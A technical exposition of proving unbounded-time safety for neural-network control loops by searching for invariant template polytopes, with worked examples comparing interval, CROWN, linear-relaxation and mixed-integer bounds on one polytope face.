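# Finding invariant polytopes for neural-network control loops by fixing face directions and shrinking offsets

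## Safety without a time limit for a plant steered by a neural network

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine or process, called the plant, and computes the plant's next input from that measurement. In a neural-network control loop, a trained neural network computes that input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots as safety-critical fields where such loops are already common. The designer marks some states as unsafe, such as two cars touching or a pole tipped too far, and the loop is safe, as the word is used here, if its state never enters them.

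Much of the software that verifies these loops covers only a fixed number of time steps. A proof for all time usually relies on an invariant set, which is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once inside, under any allowed disturbance. One way to look for such a set is to fix the directions of a polytope's faces in advance and search only for how far out each face should lie.

### The closed loop

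The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as positions, speeds or temperatures. At each time step the network π takes x and returns an input u = π(x). The plant moves to f(x, u), and a disturbance w (a gust, or an error in the model) shifts the result. Writing F(x) for f(x, π(x)) gives the closed loop, the plant together with its neural controller:

x⁺ = F(x) + w, with w in W.

Here x⁺ is the next state and W is a bounded set. The proof has to hold for the worst disturbance, so the probability of each disturbance doesn't matter.

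Most of these controllers are ReLU networks. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry with zero. The last layer only multiplies and adds. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the state space splits into regions, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

A made-up plant with one state variable is enough to show most of what follows. Let x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, so that without control any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at every step. Let the controller be a network with two ReLU neurons,

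u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

For x between −1 and 1, this gives u = −x, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.2x + w, which contracts strongly. Outside that range the input stays at −1 or +1, as with an actuator at its limit. The loop is then x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 + w for x above 1 and x⁺ = 1.2x + 1 + w for x below −1.

Many papers work in continuous time instead. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) write the loop as ẋ = f(x, π(x), w), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Invariance then means that the motion never points outward at the boundary of the set. The two forms are closely related but not interchangeable, because a discrete-time proof covers only the sampled instants, and a further argument is needed to cover what the plant does between them.

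### What a finite check leaves open

A finite check encloses the states that the loop can reach at each step up to a horizon T and compares each enclosure with the unsafe states. Akinwande and colleagues define safety this way, with T as part of the problem statement, so even a solver published in September 2026 checks safety for only T steps.

In the one-variable loop, suppose that states beyond ±10 are unsafe and that the starting states fill the interval from −4.6 to 4.6. The worst case starts at 4.6 and meets a disturbance of +0.1 at every step. Its distance from 4.5 starts at 0.1 and grows by a fifth at each step. After 20 steps the state has reached about 8.3, so a 20-step check correctly passes, but by step 22 the state is past 10. A slightly longer check would catch this failure, but a start at 4.51 takes 35 steps to fail under the same disturbance. For any horizon T, some starting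 state just above 4.5 fails only after T steps.

A second obstacle is that real tools compute enclosures rather than exact sets. Each enclosure contains some states that the loop cannot reach, and the next step starts from the whole enclosure, so the excess accumulates. Harapanahalli and colleagues cite this "wrapping effect" as a difficulty specific to feedback, and they note that finite-time guarantees do not easily extend to infinite time.

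Reinforcement learning trains controllers in episodes of limited length. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, point out that a proof without a time limit also shows whether the network has learned a strategy that still works beyond the length of its training episodes.

### What an invariant set settles

Suppose a set S contains every starting state and no unsafe states, and that for every x in S and every w in W, the next state F(x) + w is also in S. The state then starts in S and, by induction, stays there forever, so it never becomes unsafe. The argument covers any number of steps, although the condition on F(x) + w involves only one step of the loop.

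In the one-variable loop, the interval from −d to d maps into itself exactly when d lies between 0.125 and 4.5. Above 4.5, the saturated controller is too weak to keep the state inside the interval. Below 0.125, the disturbance can push the state out. For instance, when d is 0.1, the state can move from 0.1 to 0.12. A search that starts with a large set and shrinks it can therefore lose invariance by shrinking the set too far.

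The safe region as a whole is usually not invariant. In the example, the state 10 is safe, but its successor can be 11.1, which is unsafe. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) addresses the stricter problem of whether the entire safe region is invariant, for a linear plant in continuous time and a safe region that is a polytope with polytopic obstacles removed. If the entire region is not invariant, the loop may still be safe, because a smaller set containing the starting states may be invariant. The set S does not have to be a polytope. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) applies the same argument to the set of states where a second neural network's output has the required sign.

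Finite-time checks are still useful alongside invariant sets. If a check shows that every trajectory avoids the unsafe states for T steps and ends up inside a safe invariant set, then every trajectory stays safe for all time, as Harapanahalli and colleagues note in the context of monitoring running systems.

### Half-spaces, polytopes and offsets

A half-space is the set of states x with c·x ≤ d, where c is a fixed vector and c·x is the inner product. In the plane, it is everything on one side of a straight line. The vector c sets the direction the line faces, and the number d sets how far the line lies in that direction. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron.

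Stack the directions c₁, …, cₘ as the rows of a matrix C and collect the numbers d₁, …, dₘ in a vector d. The polytope is then

P(d) = {x : Cx ≤ d}.

The list of directions is the template, and each dᵢ is the offset of face i. The template alone determines whether a non-empty P(d) is bounded, whatever the offsets. *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024), a survey of polyhedral methods for linear control systems, states that a non-empty P(d) is bounded exactly when x = 0 is the only solution of Cx ≤ 0.

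With two state variables, the box template has four directions, and its inequalities are

x₁ ≤ d₁, −x₁ ≤ d₂, x₂ ≤ d₃, −x₂ ≤ d₄.

This is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Its right edge is at d₁ and its left edge at −d₂, its top at d₃ and its bottom at −d₄. The octagon template keeps these four and adds

x₁ + x₂ ≤ d₅, −x₁ − x₂ ≤ d₆, x₁ − x₂ ≤ d₇, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ d₈.

The new lines run at 45 degrees and can cut off the corners of the rectangle: d₅ the top right, d₆ the bottom left, d₇ the bottom right and d₈ the top left. When the first four offsets are 1 and the other four are 2, the slanted lines only touch the corners, and the figure is still a square. If the other four are lowered to 1.5, each corner loses a small triangle and the figure has eight sides. At 1, the slanted edges meet and form a diamond. No choice of offsets gives a square turned by 30 degrees, because the template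 lacks the directions its edges face.

The support function connects these shapes to arbitrary sets. For a set S and a direction c it is the largest value of the inner product on S:

h(c) = max {c·x : x in S}.

S lies inside P(d) exactly when h(cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every face i, so the tightest polytope of the template around S has the support values h(cᵢ) as its offsets. For example, the disc of radius 1 has a support value of 1 along each axis and √2, about 1.41, for x₁ + x₂ and the other three slanted directions. The tightest box around the disc is a square of area 4, and the tightest octagon is a regular one of area about 3.31, compared with about 3.14 for the disc.

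### Why the directions stay fixed

A polytope with m faces in n dimensions takes m(n + 1) numbers to describe if the face directions are free, and m if they are fixed. Fixing the directions also preserves a good deal of structure in the search, which is perhaps the larger gain. As Houska and colleagues note, the support value of a polytope is in general not jointly convex in its offsets and the direction of measurement, so the standard tools of convex optimization do not apply directly when the directions are free.

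With the face directions fixed, checking invariance takes m separate tests, one per face. Face i passes if the largest value of cᵢ·F(x) over x in P(d), plus the largest value of cᵢ·w over w in W, is at most dᵢ. The two maxima can be added because the state and the disturbance vary independently. If every face passes, P(d) is invariant. The function that maps d to the vector of these m sums is called the offset map. An upper bound on a sum is enough to pass the test if the bound is at most dᵢ.

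The difficulty of each test depends on F. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the test is a linear program, which solvers can handle at very large scale. A ReLU network makes F piecewise linear, and Bacci and colleagues turn the test into a mixed-integer linear program, with a zero-or-one variable for each neuron to indicate whether that neuron is active.

With a neural network in the loop, checking the corners of the polytope instead of its faces is not enough, because the worst state may lie in the interior. Checking corners is enough for a linear loop, since a linear function on a polytope takes its largest value at a corner, but there can be far more corners than faces. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners, so for n = 20 it has 40 faces and more than a million corners.

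### Where templates come from

Template polyhedra come from the analysis of computer programs. By the early 2000s, that field had two well-known ways to track the values a program's variables can take. General polyhedra were precise, but the computation they required could grow exponentially. Intervals and octagons required little computation but were rigid. In 2005 Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna proposed a compromise in *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming*. The user supplies any matrix of coefficients, which stays fixed, and a vector with one number per row of the matrix represents a set of states. Each number is computed by solving one linear program. Intervals and octagons are special cases of this method. Kapur, Zhan and Zhao (2013), in *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation*, credit the 2005 paper with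 first proposing template polyhedra.

Many offset vectors can describe the same polytope. In the octagon example, slanted offsets of 2 and of 3 give the same square. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues keep the smallest vector that describes each polytope, so they can compare two polytopes by comparing m pairs of numbers.

Program analysis and control theory use the word "invariant" differently. In program analysis, an invariant is any statement that holds in every state the program reaches. A statement is inductive if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Every inductive statement is an invariant, but not every invariant is inductive. An invariant set in control theory corresponds to an inductive statement. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give a small program that starts at x = y = 0 and may apply either of two updates at each step, one of which replaces x with x + 2y and y with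 1 − y. The inequality x ≥ 0 holds in every state the program reaches, but it is not inductive, because this update takes x = 0 and y = −5 to x = −10. The inequalities x ≥ 0 and x + 2y ≥ 0 are inductive when taken together.

Control theory has an older line of work on polyhedral invariant sets. In *On the positive invariance of polyhedral sets for discrete-time systems* (1988), Bitsoris proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a polyhedral set to be invariant under a linear discrete-time system, with linear programming duality as a main part of the proof. Blanchini surveyed the field, which had grown large by then, in *Set invariance in control* (1999). Most of the exact theory depends on the system being linear, and a ReLU network makes it nonlinear.

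Results for neural loops are fewer and more recent. Bacci and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify safety over unbounded time for neural networks that control dynamical systems. It uses templates, but it covers the reachable states with a union of many polyhedra rather than one invariant polytope, and the networks it verifies choose from a finite list of actions. The continuous-time work of Harapanahalli and colleagues is closer to the single-polytope idea because it certifies boxes, in either the original or changed coordinates, for loops with a neural controller.

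None of this guarantees that a given template contains an invariant polytope. Kapur and colleagues remark that the shape of the template determines how likely the search is to succeed. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, consider an object whose controller sets the force on it but cannot set its velocity directly. Take the box in which position and velocity both lie between −1 and 1. At the corner where both equal 1, the object is still moving outward, so its position leaves the box whatever force the controller applies. Other boxes around the origin fail in the same way, and training the controller cannot fix this. If a template does contain invariant polytopes for a given loop, how does one find offsets that work? If it contains none, how does the search end, and what can one conclude about the loop's safety?

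## Invariance as a set of inequalities between offsets

Once the directions are fixed, the offset map g turns invariance into a condition on the m offsets alone. For offsets d that describe a non-empty polytope, entry i of g(d) is

gᵢ(d) = max {cᵢ·(F(x) + w) : x in P(d), w in W}.

Entry i of g(d) is the support value of the successors of P(d) in direction cᵢ, so P(g(d)) is the smallest template polytope that contains them. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) encloses sets of states in the same way.

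P(d) is therefore invariant exactly when g(d) ≤ d, entry by entry. This holds for any F, including neural loops.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use the special case of a box and a neural loop without disturbance. They give the neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN the same box as both the set of inputs and the set that must contain the outputs. If the verifier returns "true", the box is invariant.

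In continuous time, only motion at the boundary matters. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the rate of change separately on each face of a box, and the box is invariant if no bound allows outward motion. This condition is also necessary if the bounds are exact. With looser bounds, an invariant box can fail the test, and the same can happen in discrete time when a computed upper bound replaces g. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove a corresponding result for polytopes with a given matrix of face directions by rewriting the loop with one coordinate per row of the matrix.

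### A two-variable loop

The following made-up loop is small enough to evaluate g by hand:

x₁⁺ = 0.5657(x₁ − x₂) + w₁,

x₂⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u + w₂,

u = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1, with v = −0.4343(x₁ + x₂).

Here ReLU(z) is max(0, z), and w₁ and w₂ each lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons. It returns u = v when v is between −1 and 1, −1 when v is below that range, and +1 when v is above it.

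The controller reaches its limits at x₁ + x₂ = ±2.30. Between those values, x₂⁺ is 0.5657(x₁ + x₂) plus the disturbance. Without the disturbance, the loop in this range rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.8. When x₁ + x₂ is above 2.30, the input stays at −1 and x₂⁺ is x₁ + x₂ − 1 plus the disturbance, a weaker correction than the first formula would give.

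In the octagon template, the slanted directions are now scaled to length 1, so the inequality for the top right face is (x₁ + x₂)/√2 ≤ d₅. If all eight offsets are 2, the polytope is a regular octagon with every face at distance 2 from the origin. Within it, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ each reach at most 2√2, about 2.83.

For the face x₁ ≤ 2, the largest value of 0.5657(x₁ − x₂) is 1.60, and the disturbance adds 0.1. For the face x₂ ≤ 2, the worst states have x₁ + x₂ = 2.83. The controller is at its limit there, so x₂⁺ reaches 1.83 before the disturbance and 1.93 after it. For the top right face, the worst state is the corner (2, 0.83). It moves to (0.66, 1.83), where the value in the slanted direction is 1.76. The disturbance can push both coordinates at once, which adds 0.2/√2, about 0.14. The remaining faces follow by symmetry.

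| Faces | Offset in d | Offset in g(d) | The same if the controller had no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (two faces) | 2 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| x₂ (two faces) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| Diagonal (four faces) | 2 | 1.90 | 1.74 |

Every entry of g(d) is below 2, so the octagon is invariant, even though it includes states where the controller's output is already at its limit. The slanted faces are necessary because no box is invariant for this loop.

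### Redundant faces

A face is redundant if it doesn't touch the polytope. Redundant faces don't change the result of the test g(d) ≤ d, because a successor that satisfies all the other inequalities is already in P(d) and so satisfies the redundant ones too. A program can therefore skip those faces when it checks invariance.

Redundant faces cause trouble when comparing polytopes, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues keep the smallest offsets for each polytope. To normalize d in this way, one moves each redundant face inward until it touches the polytope. This takes one linear program per face. Some of the control literature builds normalization into the invariance test. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) compares the successors' offsets with the polytope's normalized offsets, which gives the same answer as comparing them with d.

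*Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (Monniaux and Seidl, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure for octagons that runs in cubic time and needs no linear programs. The procedure first chains inequalities that share a variable. For example, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₃ ≤ 2 give x₁ − x₃ ≤ 3. It then derives bounds on single variables. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 give x₁ ≤ 2. Finally, it adds the single-variable bounds together to improve the bounds on pairs of variables.

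The offsets in g(d) need no normalization, because every face of P(g(d)) contains at least one successor. *Equi-normalized robust positively invariant sets for linear difference inclusions* (Raković and Trodden, 2025) proves this for linear loops whose matrix may vary within a known set. The same reasoning applies to any loop in which the maxima exist, including a ReLU network controlling a plant with continuous dynamics.

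### Why a smallest invariant polytope exists

The offset map g is monotone, meaning that if d ≤ d′, then g(d) ≤ g(d′). This holds because raising offsets can only add states to the polytope, and a maximum over more states cannot be lower. Trodden states this for linear loops, as do Raković and Trodden, but the argument does not require linearity.

If d is invariant, so is g(d), because applying g to both sides of g(d) ≤ d gives g(g(d)) ≤ g(d). Repeatedly applying g to an invariant d therefore never raises an offset, and tightening relies on this.

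Because g is monotone, we can also combine two invariant polytopes P(d) and P(d′) by keeping the lower of the two offsets on each face. Let m be the entrywise minimum of d and d′. Since m ≤ d, we have g(m) ≤ g(d) ≤ d. Similarly, g(m) ≤ d′, so g(m) ≤ m. Therefore, P(m) is an invariant polytope if it is non-empty.

P(m) is the intersection of P(d) and P(d′). The offsets m may need normalizing even when d and d′ do not. For example, take the rectangle with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 3, and the same rectangle turned by 90 degrees. The maximum of x₁ + x₂ is 4 in both rectangles. It is only 2 in their intersection, which is a square, but the minimum of the two offsets in that direction is still 4.

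The argument extends to any number of polytopes, even infinitely many. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, and let sᵢ be its support value in direction cᵢ, so that P(d) contains X₀ exactly when s ≤ d. Suppose there is at least one d for which P(d) is invariant and contains X₀, and let d* be the entrywise infimum of all such d. The infimum is finite because every such d satisfies s ≤ d. For every such d, g(d*) ≤ g(d) ≤ d, so g(d*) ≤ d*. Hence P(d*) is invariant, contains X₀ and lies inside every other invariant polytope of the template that contains X₀.

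Any invariant polytope with these face directions that contains the starting states X₀ also contains P(d*). So if P(d*) includes an unsafe state, no invariant polytope with these directions can prove safety from X₀. The loop may still be safe, but the proof would need other directions or another kind of set.

In the smallest polytope, each offset d*ᵢ equals the larger of sᵢ and gᵢ(d*). If some offset were higher than both, lowering it to the larger of the two would give a smaller invariant polytope that still contains X₀. So each face of P(d*) touches either a starting state or a successor.

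Program analysts know this as an instance of Tarski's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to monotone maps on a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every subset has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. *Abstract Acceleration of General Linear Loops* (2013) notes that the polyhedra of a fixed template form a complete lattice when ordered by inclusion. *A Sums-of-Squares Extension of Policy Iterations* (2015) uses the theorem to characterize the smallest fixed point as the smallest candidate that the map does not enlarge.

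Fixing the directions is essential. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (2010) points out that with free directions there is in general no smallest invariant polyhedron, because an infinite intersection of polyhedra need not be a polyhedron. For instance, a disc is the intersection of all the regular polygons drawn around it.

The starting states are also essential, though this can be easy to miss in the linear literature. Trodden considers polytopes that contain the origin, so any two of them overlap. But a neural loop might have two separate resting states, each inside its own small invariant box. If the boxes don't overlap, no non-empty invariant box lies inside both.

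All this concerns the exact map g. A computed upper bound on g may not be monotone, even if it is valid for every polytope. Harapanahalli and colleagues treat monotonicity as an extra property of a bound and show how to preserve it when building bounds for complicated functions from simpler ones.

### Why a largest one may not exist

The same argument does not establish that a given safe set contains a largest invariant template polytope, which would be useful because it would cover as many starting states as possible. Taking the entrywise maximum of the offsets of two invariant polytopes may not give an invariant polytope. Monotonicity shows only that g(max(d, d′)) is at least as large as g(d) and g(d′), but invariance requires an upper bound.

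Three state variables are enough for a counterexample. Consider the loop

x⁺ = ((x₂ + x₃)/2, 0, 0),

with no disturbance, and boxes centred at the origin. The box with half-widths (1, 2, 0) is invariant: x₂ is at most 2 and x₃ is 0, so the new x₁ is at most 1. The box with half-widths (1, 0, 2) is invariant for the same reason. The entrywise maximum gives (1, 2, 2). This box contains the state (0, 2, 2), whose successor is (2, 0, 0), outside the box.

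Each of the two invariant boxes has zero width in one coordinate, but the failure also occurs when all widths are positive. The boxes with half-widths (1, 1.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 1.9) are invariant, but the box with their maximum, (1, 1.9, 1.9), isn't. The neural network doesn't cause the failure either, since this loop is linear.

Now let the box (1, 2, 2) be the safe set. A centred box inside it with half-widths (a, b, c) is invariant exactly when (b + c)/2 ≤ a. The boxes (1, b, 2 − b), with b between 0 and 2, are therefore all invariant, and none of them contains another. Choosing the one with the largest volume gives the cube (1, 1, 1), but this cube leaves out the state (0, 2, 0), from which the loop is safe.

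The union of two invariant sets is always invariant, so any safe set that contains an invariant set has a largest one, if its shape is unrestricted. In the example, this largest set consists of the states in the box (1, 2, 2) with |x₂ + x₃| ≤ 2. The octagon template can describe this polytope, but the box template can't because it lacks the direction in which x₂ and x₃ jointly push x₁ outward.

So a search for the smallest invariant polytope has a single target. Lengthening an invariant polytope in one direction may force it to shrink in another, so anyone looking for a large one has to choose where to give up size.

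### The exact test for linear loops

When F is linear, one can write out the condition g(d) ≤ d as a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. Let the loop be x⁺ = Ax + w, and describe the disturbance set as W = {w : Ew ≤ e}. For a non-empty P(d) and a non-empty bounded W, the polytope P(d) is invariant exactly when there are matrices H and M with no negative entries such that

HC = CA, ME = C and Hd + Me ≤ d.

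Trodden adapts this form from earlier work by Hennet and Castelan. It relies on Farkas' lemma. In the version needed here, an inequality a·x ≤ b holds on all of a non-empty polyhedron {x : Cx ≤ d} exactly when one can add up the inequalities in Cx ≤ d, with non-negative weights, to get a·x on the left and a number no greater than b on the right.

Row i of H and row i of M hold the weights that prove face i. Row i of H combines the inequalities on the current state to bound cᵢ·Ax, and row i of M combines the inequalities on the disturbance to bound cᵢ·w. If such matrices exist, invariance follows in one line. For any x in P(d) and w in W,

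C(Ax + w) = HCx + MEw ≤ Hd + Me ≤ d.

The first inequality requires H and M to have no negative entries, because a negative weight would reverse the inequality it multiplies. Conversely, if the polytope is invariant, the bound on every face holds for all successors, and Farkas' lemma gives the weights.

Horváth, Song and Terlaky prove the version without disturbance in *A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance Conditions for a Linear Dynamical System* (2014) and credit Hennet with the same proof. Bitsoris had earlier treated polyhedra symmetric about the origin. To check a given polytope, Horváth and colleagues recommend solving one small linear program per row rather than solving for all of H at once. If a row has no solution, the polytope is not invariant and the computation can stop.

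By linear programming duality, the smallest bound that valid weights give for each face equals the true maximum, so Hd + Me equals g(d) when every row uses the best weights. Monniaux and Seidl point out that the set of valid weights does not depend on the offsets. For a linear loop, each gᵢ is therefore the minimum of finitely many expressions, each a weighted sum of offsets plus a constant. Because the weights are non-negative, gᵢ never decreases when an offset increases.

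The formula also shows why the entrywise maximum failed. In the three-variable example, the condition on the half-width of x₁ is (d₂ + d₃)/2 ≤ d₁. Even if two boxes both satisfy this condition, their entrywise maximum may not, because it can take d₂ from one box and d₃ from the other. A condition with only one offset on the left, such as d₂ ≤ d₁, would still hold for the maximum.

### From linear loops to the network

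In the two-variable loop, the linear test applies to the whole octagon with all offsets equal to 1. On this octagon, |x₁ + x₂| is at most 1.41, so the controller never reaches its limits and the loop is linear.

For the face x₁ ≤ 1, the next value of x₁ before the disturbance is 0.5657(x₁ − x₂), which is 0.8 times the left side of the slanted inequality (x₁ − x₂)/√2 ≤ 1. Giving that inequality a weight of 0.8 therefore proves a bound of 0.8, which the disturbance raises to 0.9. The bounds for the slanted faces come from the axis inequalities, also with a weight of 0.8, and the disturbance raises them to 0.8 + 0.14 = 0.94. Every bound is below 1, so the octagon is invariant. The same argument works for any common offset between about 0.71 and 1.63. The disturbance is too strong for the slanted faces at smaller offsets, and at larger ones the octagon extends into the region where the controller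 is at its limit.

The octagon with offsets of 2 therefore needs a separate proof for each linear piece of the network. On the piece where x₁ + x₂ is above 2.30, the next x₂ before the disturbance is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying the face inequality (x₁ + x₂)/√2 ≤ 2 by a weight of √2 bounds this by 2√2 − 1, and adding the disturbance gives the 1.93 found earlier. Each proof may also use the inequalities that define its piece.

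Some theorems about linear loops fail for neural ones. Trodden proves that g has exactly one fixed point, a d with g(d) = d, if the eigenvalues of A lie strictly inside the unit circle, W contains the origin in its interior and the template admits an invariant polytope. The proof uses the fact that doubling every offset doubles the part of g that comes from the state, which is not true when the controller has limits. For the one-variable loop with its saturating network, d = 0.125 and d = 4.5 are both fixed points of g, each giving an invariant interval from −d to d.

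The piecewise test stays exact, and this loop has only three pieces. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so listing them all is rarely feasible for a network of realistic size.

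## Computing one offset through the neural network

An upper bound on gᵢ(d) is enough to show that face i passes, so a search doesn't have to list the network's linear pieces. A neural-network verifier or an optimizer can compute this bound for each face, and the bounds together form a certified offset bound, ĝ(d).

If the bound is loose, the check ĝ(d) ≤ d can fail even when P(d) is invariant. Rounding errors aside, P(d) is always invariant when the check passes, because ĝ(d) ≤ d implies g(d) ≤ d. When the check fails, simulation can sometimes prove that P(d) is not invariant by finding a single state in P(d) whose successor is outside P(d).

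The test case below is the face x₂ ≤ 2 of the octagon with all offsets 2, in the two-variable loop. A bound on the face's new offset passes if it is at most 2, and the exact new offset is 1.93.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. To find the upper end of a neuron's interval, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the lower end. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

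On the octagon, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2.83 and 2.83, so v lies between −1.23 and 1.23. The first neuron receives v + 1 and outputs a value between 0 and 2.23. The second receives v − 1 and outputs a value between 0 and 0.23. Since u is the first output minus the second minus 1, the interval for u runs from −1.23 to 1.23, which is wider than the true range of −1 to 1. The upper end is too high because it combines an output of 2.23 from the first neuron with 0 from the second, and no single v produces both.

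The next x₂ is x₁ + x₂ + u + w₂, so the interval bound for the face is 2.83 + 1.23 + 0.1 = 4.16.

### Why plant and network need a joint bound

Better bounds on the network alone hardly help. Even with the exact range of u, the result is 2.83 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.93, about twice the true value. This sum combines x₁ + x₂ = 2.83 with u = 1, but the controller outputs −1 at that point and outputs 1 only when x₁ + x₂ is at most −2.30.

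Treating u as independent of x tests whether the polytope is invariant under every input signal in the range of u, so the test can succeed only if invariance doesn't depend on which of those inputs the controller applies. In this loop, every regular octagon centred at the origin fails the test with separate bounds, because the term x₁ + x₂ alone reaches 1.41d when all faces have offset d.

Some tools combine separate bounds. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) builds two kinds of interval bound for continuous-time loops, one of which feeds interval bounds on the network into interval bounds on the plant. *DRIP* (2022) computes backwards from a target set to the states that can reach it. It relaxes the whole closed loop, whereas earlier backward methods relaxed only the controller.

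A joint bound has to keep track of how u depends on x, but it can be computed in separate steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) first bounds the controller above and below by affine functions of the state, then optimizes over the states in the input set. Because these bounds on u still depend on x, a large x₁ + x₂ comes with a low u.

### Linear relaxation

Let p be the input of a ReLU neuron and a its output, and suppose that p can range from l to h. If l ≥ 0 or h ≤ 0, the neuron is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. Otherwise the neuron is called unstable, and the triangle relaxation replaces it with three inequalities:

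a ≥ 0, a ≥ p, a ≤ h(p − l)/(h − l).

The constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over the neuron's input range. If the plant is linear and every unstable neuron is relaxed this way, maximizing cᵢ·x⁺ over P(d) becomes a linear program.

For the test face, the first neuron has l = −0.23 and h = 2.23, and its upper inequality is a₁ ≤ 0.907(v + 1.228). The second neuron enters u with a minus sign, so only its lower inequalities matter. The linear program gives 1.93, which is exact because the worst states have v = −1.228, at the end of the first neuron's range, where the top edge of the triangle meets the ReLU. The values for the other seven faces are exact for the same reason. A worst state in the middle of an unstable neuron's range would generally leave a gap between the linear program's value and the exact one.

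CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, avoids solving a linear program over all the neurons. It starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backwards to the input, replacing each neuron with one line. For an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets a lower line. Here the starting expression is

x₁ + x₂ + a₁ − a₂ − 1 + w₂.

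Replacing a₁ with 0.907(v + 1.228) and a₂ with 0, and then writing v in terms of the state, gives

x₂⁺ ≤ 0.606(x₁ + x₂) + 0.114 + w₂.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the octagon is again 1.93. The lower line can be a ≥ αp, and any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The variant α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient descent. Akinwande and colleagues note that this makes its bounds competitive with those of linear programming, and that the method runs efficiently on graphics processors.

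However, standard CROWN takes a box as its input set. The smallest box around the octagon is the square with |x₁| ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 2, where x₁ + x₂ reaches 4, and CROWN's bound over that square is 3.10. The octagon fails the test because the square omits the slanted faces that made the octagon invariant.

There are two ways to put them back. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the network's input as a linear function of new variables that range over a box. This works for parallelotopes and for the regular octagon, which is the image of a four-dimensional box. For general template polytopes, which are not images of boxes, one can instead maximize CROWN's final linear expression over P(d) with a small linear program. The neuron ranges l and h should also be computed over the polytope. If they are computed over the square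 and only the last step uses the octagon, the bound is 2.33, and the test still rejects an invariant polytope.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, run CROWN on the whole closed loop. They describe it as taking a matrix C of face directions and returning the offsets d of a polytope that encloses all successors, so each offset is a certified bound. Their experiments use only boxes. For a model of a steered vehicle, simulated trajectories often suggested an invariant set near the goal, but the bounds were too loose to prove one. They then trained the controller with a penalty on changes in the computed box from one step to the next. With the new controller, the box for step 23 fell inside the box for step 22, so one CROWN step proved the step 22 box invariant.

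### Exact mixed-integer encoding

The exact method adds a variable b to each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use the following constraints, here with the letters from above:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ p, a ≤ p − l(1 − b), a ≤ hb, b in {0, 1}.

When b = 1, the second and third constraints force a = p. When b = 0, the first and fourth force a = 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the constraints recovers the triangle relaxation, so a mixed-integer solver works with that relaxation before it starts to fix neurons.

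The full program for face i maximizes cᵢ·x⁺ subject to Cx ≤ d, the disturbance constraints, the plant equations and these constraints for every unstable neuron. Its optimal value is exactly gᵢ(d) if the plant is linear. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid upper bound.

| Method for the face x₂ ≤ 2 | Bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4.16 | No |
| Exact range of u, independent of x | 3.93 | No |
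| CROWN over the enclosing square | 3.10 | No |
| Neuron ranges from the square, maximum over the octagon | 2.33 | No |
| Triangle relaxation or CROWN, octagon throughout | 1.93 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer program | 1.93 | Yes |

In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so it helps to reduce that number by computing tight ranges before solving the program. On the octagon with all offsets 1, neither neuron is unstable, so the program has no zero-or-one variables. In the TORA benchmark, where a rotating actuator steadies a cart, the same authors used CROWN to compute the ranges and cut the number of unstable neurons from 126 to 53. They report a time saving of only 13%, so the number of unstable neurons is a poor guide to solving time. The weights also matter. With a retrained network that had the same layer sizes, the whole TORA analysis took about 2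 seconds instead of 562.

Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN instead reach exact answers by splitting the problem whenever a relaxed bound is too loose. They either cut the input set in two or bound one neuron's active and inactive states separately. In the 2.33 case, one split is enough. The bound is 1.93 with the first neuron inactive and 1.40 with it active, so the exact offset is 1.93, the larger of the two.

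### Nonlinear plants

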